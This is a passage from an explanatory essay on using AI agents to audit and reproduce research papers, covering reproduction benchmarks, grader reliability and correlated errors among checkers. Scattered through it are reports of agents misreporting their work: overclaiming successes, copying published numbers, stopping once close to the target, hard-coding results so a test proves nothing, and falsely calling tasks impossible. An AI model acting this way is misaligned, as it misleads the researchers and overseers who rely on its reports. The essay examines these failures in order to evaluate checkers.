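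Cost is one reason for those limits. SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost a median of about $8,900 per paper at public cloud prices. The estimate was over $100,000 for 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. Checkers that only read a paper are far cheaper. Agents have made the labour of a rerun much cheaper, but rerunning a study that trained large models still takes as much computing power as the original, unless someone finds a faster method.

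Two of SAI's findings are specific enough to judge individually. One paper's main selling point was that its method trains only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In the released model, the figure was 6.31 percent, about eight times as high. Either the claim is wrong or the released model is not the one the paper describes. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its code included neither the model nor any script that could calculate the scores.

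The academic study *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, found similar gaps between papers and their code. It used an agent to compare a random sample of 100 experimental NeurIPS 2025 papers with their code. The agent mainly inspected the code and did not rerun whole studies, although it wrote small programs to test about half of its findings. It raised 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with available code and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. It found code that produced every result it traced in only 8 percent of the papers. Most of the discrepancies involved incomplete code or differences between the code and the method described in the paper.

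These reports seem to be much more reliable than those from models that search papers for errors. Eleven machine learning researchers examined 120 of the findings and judged 1.7 percent incorrect and 10.0 percent either incorrect or trivial. A second model had already tried to refute each finding, which probably removed many mistakes. The findings are also easier to check, since each points to a passage in the paper and a place in the code that a reader can compare.

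### A public challenge with 6,816 logbooks

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, invited the public to reproduce ICML 2026 papers with agents. According to a summary of *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, which Abid wrote for Hugging Face, 1,221 people took part over 19 days and published 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers. Each logbook records what an agent ran and what it found.

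The judging system marked at least one claim as verified in 51 percent of the papers. It marked every claim as reproduced in 266 papers (12 percent) and at least one claim as falsified or contested in 23 percent. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because files were missing or the agents had run only small versions of the experiments.

These percentages combine reruns with rebuilt experiments, so they don't measure how often ICML papers pass a rerun. In its instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face told them to attempt a paper even if it had no code. It also let them replace a commercial model with a similar open one when the commercial model was not the paper's own contribution, so a result that differs from the paper's may come from the substitution.

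The scoring gave participants a reason to prefer claims that they could settle with little work. Verifying or falsifying a claim earned two points, a small-scale "toy" test earned one, and an inconclusive test earned nothing. In *Falsification logbook*, a participant declared all six claims of one paper false by doing arithmetic on its tables. For example, the paper reported a drop of 45 percent, but its own numbers gave 35.19 percent. That may well be a real mistake, but the agent found it in seconds without running any experiment. Another entry, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested whether a language model solved more problems when it had several attempts. It argued that most of the conference's language-model papers claim some improvement of this sort, and predicted that the test would earn four toy points.

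One model, GLM-5.2, judged all the logbooks, and the organisers planned to review only the winners' entries themselves, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). A commenter replying to ProCreations, the second-place participant, rebuilt the leaderboard from its public data and found 405 claims that GLM-5.2 had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another.

One of these conflicts is about a mathematical statement that should hold for a range of values of a parameter α, including the endpoint 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 in 60 settings and found that the statement failed. Another participant found that it held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and attributed a failure at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because the evidence in each supported its conclusion. But a single counterexample disproves a general statement, so if ProCreations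 calculated correctly, the statement is false.

People confirmed some of the flaws the agents found. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code optimised a different quantity from the one in its theory, and an evaluation distorted by meaningless filler symbols in the input. Some authors agreed with the findings and began corrections. But reviewers also overturned some of the claimed falsifications, and Abid concludes that people still have to check the agents' work for faulty assumptions.

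### How to read a match or a failure

When a rerun matches, the published numbers follow from the published code and data, which rules out invented results that the code can't produce. But the method may still be wrong, as in the breakfast study.

A match also checks only the steps included in the package. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) organised human reruns of economics and political science studies from journals that enforce data-sharing rules. Nearly all the packages included cleaned data, ready for analysis, but only about 30 percent included the raw data. If the breakfast researchers had accidentally deleted one school while cleaning their file, rerunning the code on the cleaned file would still reproduce their result, and the package might not reveal the loss.

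Failures are harder to interpret because they have so many possible causes.

| Cause of the failure | What it means for the published result | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| A file or script is missing | The result may be right, but outsiders can't confirm it | Ask the authors for the file |
| A software library has changed | The result may depend on one version of the library | Install the version the authors used |
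| The study used a model that its owner has withdrawn | Nobody outside the owner can repeat the exact experiment | Test the claim with another model |
| The experiment is too expensive | The result remains untested | Run a smaller version and label it as one |
| The code runs but gives a different number | The package does not support the published number | Check the agent's repairs, then ask the authors |

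Four of the ICML papers that SAI audited relied on models that are no longer available, so outsiders can no longer repeat those experiments exactly. 程 stresses that a failed reproduction is very different from fraud. Only the last row of the table is direct evidence against a published number, and the agent may have caused that difference.

Counting every failure against a paper would also penalise authors for sharing their work, because SAI could not find a missing script or a mismatched table in the 64 ICML papers without public code. A journal that publishes rerun results could avoid rewarding such papers by listing "no code available" as a separate outcome.

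## Agents that rebuild a study from its description or test it on new data

An agent that rebuilds a study writes its own code, so unlike a rerun, it can't inherit the authors' bugs. Rebuilding also tests the description. If the authors left out a step, the agent has to guess, and its guess can change the result.

### How two honest rebuilds can differ

Suppose the breakfast study's code has no bug, but some pupils took the maths test twice and the authors did not state which score they used. One agent takes each pupil's first score and finds a difference of 3 points between the groups. Another agent takes the best score. In the breakfast group, 60 of the 300 pupils improved by 10 points on their second attempt, which raises the group's average by 60 × 10 / 300 = 2 points. In the other group only 30 pupils did so, which raises its average by 1 point. The second agent gets the published difference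 of 4 points. Neither agent made a mistake, but a quarter of the published effect depends on an unreported choice.

*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from astronomy. A 2022 study measured how far a population of metal-poor stars spreads around the centre of the Milky Way and reported about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or 8,800 light-years. The study's description left open which stars to include, whether to leave out the region near the galaxy's plane, and whether to correct a known offset in the measurements that give the stars' distances. Three options for the first choice and two for each of the others make 12 possible analyses. Agents ran all 12 and got results from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, with only one at about 2.7.

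That match is weak evidence that the agents found the analysis the astronomers had used. If 12 results are spread evenly between 2.16 and 3.53, about one of them will round to 2.7 by chance. The broader conclusion was more robust, since every early rebuild attempt found that these stars concentrate towards the galaxy's centre.

The paper did state the offset, but the agents did not connect it with the later calculation until the 12 results showed how much it mattered. An experienced astronomer might have made the connection immediately. The study also found that 11 of 13 astronomy papers from Nature had at least one gap that forced an agent to choose. An expert reviewed each reported gap, but some may likewise reflect what the agents failed to infer.

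### Rebuilding machine learning experiments

In April 2025, OpenAI released *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the best-known early test of whether agents can rebuild a study. Agents had to rebuild 20 papers from the ICML 2024 conference without the authors' code. The OpenAI team worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 checkpoints, each testing whether the code contains a certain step, whether it ran, or whether a result matches. A model marks each checkpoint as passed or failed, and the score is a weighted average. The best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, people with machine learning PhDs reached 41.4 percent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 percent for OpenAI's o1. The papers' authors had also supplied clarifications, so the task was easier than rebuilding from a paper alone.

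*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) varied how much of the code an agent had to rebuild. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, starts with the working code of four papers and removes one or more functions (self-contained pieces of code, averaging 26 lines). The agent reads the paper with its numerical results removed, rewrites the missing functions and runs the experiments. It passes if every result is within 5 percent of what the original code gives. The best agent passed 36.5 percent of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6 percent with two. With five missing, most models passed almost none.

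This steep fall is roughly what we should expect if each function is a separate chance to fail. An agent that succeeds 36.5 percent of the time with one function would succeed 13 percent of the time with two and less than 1 percent with five. Even an agent that wrote each function correctly 95 percent of the time would get all 20 functions in a long rebuild right only 36 percent of the time, unless it could find and fix its own mistakes.

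In the more recent *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose one central result in advance and decided how closely an agent had to match it.

| What the authors had released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 27% |
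| No code, but the data are public | 33 | 15% |

When there was no code, the most common failure was that an agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 38 of 132 attempts. In the successful rebuilds, the agents checked a component against a number in the paper before running the full experiment. Failed attempts used on average only 29 percent of the available computing time, so more time would probably not have helped most of them.

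Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. More generally, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that almost all the test results it reviews come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. One of those tests is PRBench, on which no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish. The best current agents would probably score higher.

### Results from social science and astrophysics

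Agents have done much better at rebuilding statistical analyses in social science. Kohler and colleagues tested their system, which gives agents the methods, the data and blank results tables, on 48 papers in economics and political science. People had already confirmed that the original code reproduced the results. The best combination, the model GPT-5.4 in the agent program OpenCode, produced 81 percent of the papers' coefficients, which are mostly estimates of the size of an effect. Of the coefficients it produced, 91 percent had the same sign as the original, while always guessing "positive" would have been right 68 percent of the time. Counting the coefficients it failed to produce, it got the sign right for about 74 percent of the total.

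Over 80 percent of the coefficients it produced also fell within the original's 95 percent confidence interval. This is a lenient standard for a rebuild, because a confidence interval allows for chance in which people a study sampled, while the agent had the same sample and should get the same number. If the breakfast study reported an effect of 4 points with an interval from 1 to 7, a rebuild that found 1.5 would pass. By a stricter measure, the best agents rebuilt a little over a fifth of the tables almost exactly, with the average cell within 2 percent of the original.

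Kohler and colleagues had a model compare the agents' code with the original code to find the causes of the differences. It attributed the largest share to papers whose descriptions were incomplete or contradicted their own code. In one case, the data identified political parties by number, but the paper did not explain the numbers. Claude Code treated 100 as the Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode used 200, which was correct. An agent can therefore score higher by guessing correctly what a paper leaves out. Mistakes by the agents were the second largest cause, and strong agents made fewer of them.

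The same agent can also get different results each time it rebuilds a paper. When two of the agents rebuilt 20 of the papers three times each, most tables kept a similar grade, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. One failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence against a paper. Several rebuilds that match each other but not the paper would be a better reason to contact the authors.

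Agents scored much lower in astrophysics. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) divided 20 papers into 111 tasks, most written by one of the paper's own authors. The agents rebuilt results from the original studies' data and did not test them on new data, despite the benchmark's name. An answer had to be within a tolerance set by the author. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 22 percent.

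Experts who read the logs found that many agents had given up early, wrongly claiming that a task was impossible or needed too much computing power. Others had replaced the paper's method with a simpler one, or had written programs that ran out of time or memory. Ye and colleagues warn that other readers may miss errors of method that a specialist can spot. The difference from social science doesn't show that astrophysics papers are less reliable, because the astrophysics test used older models and counted a task as a success only if all its numbers were right. Many of the tasks also required specialised software, whereas most social science papers use standard statistical methods.

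### Claims that failed when people tested them

All these benchmarks reward an agent for arriving at the published result. An agent that always returned the published number would get a perfect score but be useless as a check. Suppose half the claims in a field are true, and an agent confirms 90 percent of both the true and the false ones. A claim it confirms still has only a 50 percent chance of being true. If it confirmed only 20 percent of the false claims, that chance would be 82 percent. To estimate how often an agent confirms false claims, researchers need claims that are known to fail.

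*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. The teams confirmed 20 and failed to confirm 19. The Center for Open Science, which leads the project, says in its announcement *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) that agents must therefore show they can recognise when a result does not hold.

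The agent reads the original paper, searches the web for new data and preregisters its hypothesis, data and planned analysis. It then receives the new data that the human team used, whether or not its own search succeeded. It runs the analysis and decides whether the effect is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 30 of the 39 claims (76.9 percent). An agent that always answered "confirmed" would have scored 51 percent. That baseline depends heavily on the mix of claims. An earlier version of the benchmark had 14 claims that people had confirmed and only 5 that they had not, so always answering "confirmed" would have scored 74 percent, compared with GPT-5's 79 percent. GPT-5's detailed scores on that version imply that it recognised all five failures but also rejected four of the 14 confirmed claims, so it was not simply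 repeating the published conclusions.

In the main test, the agents also had the human team's code, which made their work closer to a rerun on new data. GPT-5's verdicts matched the human ones less often when it had to write the code itself. It had even more trouble finding the data. On a set of 19 claims, it found at least one of the required sources for 12 claims and all of them for only three, so an agent working alone would often have had no suitable data. The human verdicts can also be wrong, since a replication with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect has a 20 percent chance of missing it.

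### When a model grades the rebuild

Starace and colleagues found that an expert could need tens of hours to grade one attempt to reproduce a paper, so they used a model to do the grading. Grading with the model cost about $66 per attempt and reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders, compared with 0.49 for random grading. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.

Salunkhe and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as an auditor and told it to distrust the agent's own report. It traced each reported number to the run that produced it, and could recalculate results from the saved files. The agents claimed 128 successes, but the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, and the auditor confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

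People graded the same runs without seeing the auditor's scores, and the auditor's F1 against their grades was 0.82 for successful runs. If the people also confirmed about 73 runs, they and the auditor both confirmed about 60 of the same runs. The overall success rate would then be about right, but people would have rejected roughly one in six of the runs the auditor confirmed.

A grader matters even more if its scores also train the agent. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks made by removing one results figure at a time from 100 well-known papers. The agent has one hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the missing figure by experiment, and it has to design a smaller experiment if the original was too large. The paper's agent, Faraday, is a 27-billion-parameter model that plans the work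 and gives much of the coding to the far larger GPT-5.5.

On 60 percent of tasks from scientific fields outside its training, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone. Its average score was 6 percent higher than Claude's and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5's. Help from GPT-5.5 can't explain this lead, because the same small model had that help before its training and did worse than the other agents.

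The grader was also GPT-5.5, using criteria that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for each task. Falck and colleagues had researchers rank some of the same attempts and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.19 between the grader and a person, and 0.30 between two people. If there are no ties, the grader and a person agree on which of two attempts is better about 60 percent of the time, and two people agree about 65 percent of the time. These tasks were unusually contentious because Falck and colleagues picked ones on which their grader disagreed with a simpler grader.

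The grader agreed with itself much more often, about 83 percent of the time. This consistency is useful in training, but it also means Faraday could learn whatever the grader consistently prefers. Testing Faraday on new tasks doesn't remove any advantage this gives it, because the same grader scores them. In a separate study, people preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but these were all cases where the grader had given Faraday a large lead. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, this can't show that people prefer Faraday on average.

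When the result is a number, a simple program can do the grading, as it did for the social science and astrophysics papers. The program has no preferences for an agent to exploit, but it marks an equivalent answer in different units as wrong. In the social science test, many of the largest apparent failures were unit mismatches, such as an agent reporting cents where the paper had dollars. The program also can't detect whether a matching number came from the right method.

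### The pull of the known answer

Agents that rebuild a study sometimes copy the published numbers, as agents do in reruns. In the astrophysics test, some agents scored at least 15 to 20 percent higher when Ye and colleagues left the answers in the papers. These agents often copied a number after failing several times to calculate it. An auditor can catch this by looking for the calculation behind each number.

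An agent that calculates everything but stops once it gets close to the published number is harder to catch, because every line of its code is defensible. In the version of the breakfast study with two test scores, such an agent tries the first score, gets 3 points, switches to the best score, gets 4 and reports a successful rebuild. If the published number is wrong but each reasonable analysis still has a 10 percent chance of landing near it, an agent that tries 12 independent analyses has a 72 percent chance of at least one match.

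Hiding the number helps, but an agent may still know what the result is supposed to look like. One Replica task involved a figure showing that a game-playing agent could learn skills by exploring and then use them on new tasks. In its best attempt, Claude wrote the necessary skills into the program, so the program never tested whether the game-playing agent could learn them.

To test whether the models had memorized the papers during training, Ye and colleagues had the agents guess the answers without running code. The agents were right less than 9 percent of the time, which suggests that memorization explains only a limited part of the scores.

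An agent's expectations can affect its choice of analysis or its interpretation of the results. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas explored different ways of analysing the data. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), agents were told to choose the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed, but one of the agents almost always concluded that the hypothesis was right. Whoever judges a rebuild should therefore compare its numbers with the original paper's and give little weight to the agent's summary.

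However, Salunkhe and colleagues found that successful agents used some of the published numbers to check their work, so hiding every number would remove that check. A compromise is to reveal numbers that help the agent find its mistakes and hide the result under test. For example, an agent rebuilding the breakfast study could see how many pupils were in each group but not the 4-point difference. Where the description leaves a choice open, the agent can list the reasonable analyses before it starts and report all their results, as Wang and colleagues did with their 12. Readers can then see how much the answer depends on the choice, even if one of the results matches the paper.

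## Why a second check is worth less when mistakes are shared

An editor who doesn't fully trust one AI referee can ask another. A simple calculation shows how much the second referee helps when the two share some of their mistakes.

### What two approvals are worth

Suppose a journal receives 2,000 papers, half of them sound. A referee approves 90 percent of the sound papers and 20 percent of the unsound ones, so 900 sound and 200 unsound papers pass. The probability that an approved paper is sound is 900 / 1,100, or 82 percent.

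A second referee with the same error rates then reads the 1,100 approved papers. If the two referees' mistakes are independent, the second referee approves 810 of the sound papers and 40 of the unsound ones, so a paper with two approvals has a 95 percent chance of being sound. If the second referee is an exact copy of the first, it approves all 1,100 papers and the chance stays at 82 percent.

Most pairs of referees probably share some of their mistakes but not all. Suppose the new referee repeats the earlier verdict on a random half of the papers and judges the other half independently. Then 855 sound and 120 unsound papers pass both checks, so a paper that passes both has an 88 percent chance of being sound. The second approval adds about 6 percentage points, compared with 13 if the new referee judged every paper independently.

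A second check loses value when both referees approve the same unsound papers. If they shared only their mistakes on sound papers, rejecting the same good work, a paper approved by both would still have an over 95 percent chance of being sound. So an editor needs to know how often a referee approves an unsound paper that another referee has already approved. The overall rate of agreement is a poor substitute, because two excellent referees often agree because both are right.

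### Why separate checkers fail on the same cases

Referees can share mistakes without copying each other. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, so that one team's bug won't bring down the whole system. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proves that if some inputs are harder than others, such programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if each team works alone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI models that build software and AI models that check it.

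The same mathematics works for an author and a checker. Let b(x) be the chance that the author makes a flaw in case x, which might be one step of an analysis, and let t(x) be the chance that the checker misses that flaw. Assume that within any one case the two err independently, so a flaw gets past both with probability b(x)t(x). Averaged over all cases, this is E[bt], where E stands for the average. The covariance of b and t is by definition E[bt] − E[b]E[t], so

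P(escape) = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The first term, E[b]E[t], is the product of the two average error rates. The covariance is positive if the checker tends to make mistakes where the author does.

Suppose 20 percent of cases are hard and the rest are easy. The author makes a flaw in 80 percent of the hard cases and 5 percent of the easy ones, and the checker misses flaws at the same rates. Both have an average error rate of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 20 percent. If their errors were independent, 4 percent of cases would have an undetected flaw. The actual share is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05², or 13 percent.

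A flaw is a sign that a case is hard. Only a fifth of all cases are hard, but they contain four fifths of the author's flaws. The checker therefore misses 65 percent of the author's flaws, although it would miss only 20 percent if they were spread evenly over all the cases.

The table compares this checker with three others that might check the same author.

| Checker | Misses in hard cases | Misses in easy cases | Average miss rate | Cases with an undetected flaw |
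|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weak spots as the author | 80% | 5% | 20% | 13% |
| Equally good everywhere | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Opposite weak spots | 5% | 23.75% | 20% | 1.75% |
| Equally mediocre everywhere | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The mediocre checker misses fewer of the author's errors than the checker that shares the author's weak spots, even though the mediocre checker's average miss rate is two and a half times as high. Recall on planted errors is therefore not enough to choose a checker. In this example, the checker with the shared weak spots would have a recall of 80 percent on a test with evenly scattered planted errors, but it finds only 35 percent of the author's own errors.

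Ghanem proposes measuring this gap with a coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed escape rate divided by the rate that independence predicts. It also equals the checker's miss rate on the author's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws planted independently of the author. Here the ratio is 13 / 4, or 3.25. A ratio of 1 means the author and checker fail independently, and a ratio below 1 means the checker is especially good at catching this author's flaws. The ratio applies to a specific author and checker, so the same checker can be nearly independent of one author and strongly correlated with another.

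Highly reliable authors and checkers can still fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003 percent of inputs. In the example they both fail on 0.37 percent, more than a hundred times as many, because nearly all inputs are easy for every program and the failures are concentrated in the few that are hard. Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately written programs fail independently on average only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never come up. They considered equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

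Ghanem argues that shared training makes the problem worse for AI models. A model trained on a lot of code or prose with a certain flaw learns to produce the flaw and to treat it as normal, so a similarly trained model will tend to overlook it. Buying the checker from another company may not help much, because companies train on overlapping public text. Verification standards for software have relied on separation between organisations, but two separate organisations can use the same model. Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis that AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together, because nobody has yet measured this across all three.

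### Juries and the effective number of votes

A journal could also ask many models and follow the majority. The classic argument for this is a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. In the version given by the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters choose between two possible answers, and each is right with the same probability, above one half. If their votes are right or wrong independently, a larger odd-numbered jury is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each voter is right 62 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right 77 percent of the time and a majority of 101 more than 99 percent.

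Jurors' votes may not be independent even if they vote in secret and never speak to each other, because they hear the same witnesses and may share a language, a method or a set of assumptions. If the main witness is a convincing liar, most of them will reach the same wrong verdict. Similarly, models that referee a paper all read the same manuscript, which may leave out the fact that would have revealed the flaw.

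If we consider only juries that face the same evidence and share the same influences, their votes may be independent. But each juror who hears the lying witness is probably wrong more often than right, so the theorem's other condition, competence, fails. *Jury Theorems* calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

Suppose the evidence is clear in 80 percent of cases, where each voter is right 70 percent of the time, and misleading in the other 20 percent, where each is right only 30 percent of the time. Each voter's average accuracy is again 62 percent. A majority of nine is right 74 percent of the time, only three points less than with independent votes. But a majority of 101 is right only 80 percent of the time, and a larger jury can do no better, because a large jury is almost always wrong when the evidence misleads.

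A larger panel can even do worse. Eckhardt and Lee describe a population of programs that are always right except on a few inputs, where 60 percent of the programs fail. On those inputs, a majority of three programs fails 65 percent of the time, and the failure rate keeps rising as the panel grows. They also proved that a majority is on average at least as good as one program if, roughly, inputs on which 60 percent of programs fail are no more common than inputs on which 40 percent fail, and likewise for 70 and 30 percent and every other such pair. *Jury Theorems* uses essentially the same condition for human voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) write that more defensible assumptions can support the conclusion that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

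A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of language models. Let φ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. If each vote has variance v, the average of k votes has variance (v / k)(1 + (k − 1)φ). The average of n independent votes has variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

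n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

As k grows, n approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from nine judges to 100 adds less than one effective vote. Lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 gives nine judges the value of five independent ones, more than any number of judges could provide at 0.3.

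The formula is only an approximation for majority votes. In the example with misleading evidence, the correlation between two voters' errors is about 0.11, so the ceiling is about nine effective votes. Nine independent voters would be right 77 percent of the time, which is close to the true limit of 80 percent. But a panel whose errors are slightly correlated on every question can have the same overall correlation as one that fails together on a few. For this reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail.

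### When repeated evidence confirms more than varied evidence

Philosophers of science have studied a more general version of the problem. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) calls a result robust if it stays the same when obtained in several independent ways, such as with different instruments, experiments or sets of assumptions.

Wimsatt explains the value of robustness by comparing a single chain of fallible steps with independent chains. If an argument has m steps in a row, each with an independent chance p of being wrong, it is right with probability (1 − p)^m. With 20 steps and a 2 percent chance of error in each, that is 67 percent. Two independent arguments of this kind both fail 11 percent of the time, so at least one is right 89 percent of the time.

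A second argument helps less if it shares steps with the first. If both depend on the same first ten steps and separate only afterwards, at least one is right 79 percent of the time. A study rebuilt with new code also shares early steps with the original, because the new analysis still depends on how the original researchers collected and recorded their data.

Wimsatt uses the term "illusory robustness" for agreement between methods that people wrongly assume are independent. An example is a second programmer repeating the misreading of the 99s in the school breakfast study.

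All this suggests that, other things being equal, evidence from independent sources supports a claim more strongly than repeated evidence from one source. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that it can be false.

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, when we don't know which. Suppose a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true. Each instrument has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one says "yes" 20 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true. After one "yes", the claim has a 69 percent chance of being true. A second "yes" raises this to 84 percent if it comes from another, independent instrument, but to 88 percent if it comes from the same one.

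Repetition does better here because it also tests the instrument. The chance that the instrument is reliable rises from 20 percent to 38 percent after one "yes" and to 76 percent after two, because an instrument that gives random answers would return "yes" twice only 4 percent of the time.

If r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive result, repeating a test with the same instrument gives more support than using two independent instruments only when 2a + r / (1 − r) is less than 1. If unreliable instruments gave positive results half the time, two independent instruments would give more support.

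The result also depends on how unreliable sources behave. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) replaces the random answers with a systematic bias. The variety-of-evidence thesis then holds when sources are either fully independent or fully dependent. Suppose that 20 percent of unreliable instruments always give a "yes" and the rest always give a "no". A second "yes" from the same instrument leaves the chance that the hypothesis is true at 69 percent, while a "yes" from an independent instrument raises it to 84 percent. But Claveau found that the thesis can fail again when sources are only partly independent.

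Language models are prone to both random error and bias. In the SPOT tests, models from early 2025 rarely found the same errors on every run, so their reports were partly random. An objection that a model repeats in eight separate runs is less likely to be a random slip. But a model that misunderstands a statistical method may repeat the same false objection every time, and asking again won't reveal the misunderstanding. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) proposes a formal model closer to this situation, in which reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones don't always give the same answer.

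Another approach, from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, is roughly that a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation for the earlier results. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) discusses this theory and examines its limits when the methods being compared are themselves models. In the breakfast study, one rival explanation is that every analysis misread the 99s. Opening the data file and counting the pupils with a score of 99 would test this directly, but ten more referees' reports on the manuscript would not.

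### Checkers with different weak spots

In the earlier table, the checker with opposite weak spots lets through fewer flaws than it would if the two checkers' mistakes were independent. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that this is possible in theory. They extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written with deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

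The same reasoning applies to methods of finding mistakes. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, illustrate it with an experiment on two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. The data cover 27 students who looked for faults by reading the code and 36 who tested how the programs behaved. In one program, 94 percent of the testers but only 15 percent of the code readers missed a particular fault. The readers did worse on another fault, which 81 percent of them missed, compared with 28 percent of the testers.

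From these miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults different pairs of checkers would leave undetected.

| Pair of checkers | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if difficulty were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A mixed pair of one reader and one tester does best on both programs, even though testers are less effective than readers on average. On program 2, it also does better than it would if the two missed faults independently. On program 1, the covariance is slightly positive and the mixed pair is still the best, so methods don't need opposite weak spots to be worth combining. The evidence is limited because there were only 16 faults, and the figures for pairs were calculated from the results of students who each used one method.

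Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if two methods would do equally well when applied twice, applying each once is better than repeating either, provided that the methods differ in how hard each fault is to find. But if one method is much weaker, two rounds of the stronger one may find more. Choosing the best combination therefore requires knowing how good each method is and which faults it misses. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming that two programs in a real application would fail together less often than if their failures were independent. An experiment by Knight and Leveson had already shown that separately written programs tend to fail together. Methods of finding faults seem more likely to have opposite weaknesses, as the railway data suggest.

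How an editor combines the results matters too. Suppose one checker catches only statistical errors, another only coding errors and a third only false citations. Together they cover all three kinds, but a majority vote would catch nothing, because two checkers would always outvote the one that found the error. The 2001 review likewise warns that using different methods can make a two-out-of-three vote less reliable. An editor with such a panel should follow up a serious objection from any one checker, even though this means examining false alarms from all three.

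## How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often models fail on the same cases. Most used short questions with known answers, because a program can score thousands of those in minutes. In two 2026 tests, researchers planted errors in whole papers and counted those that every system missed.

### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the three wrong options. On the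 other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often that happens. Random choice is also a weak baseline. Exam writers try to make the wrong options tempting, so two students who had never met would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Kim and colleagues did not test people on the same questions for comparison.

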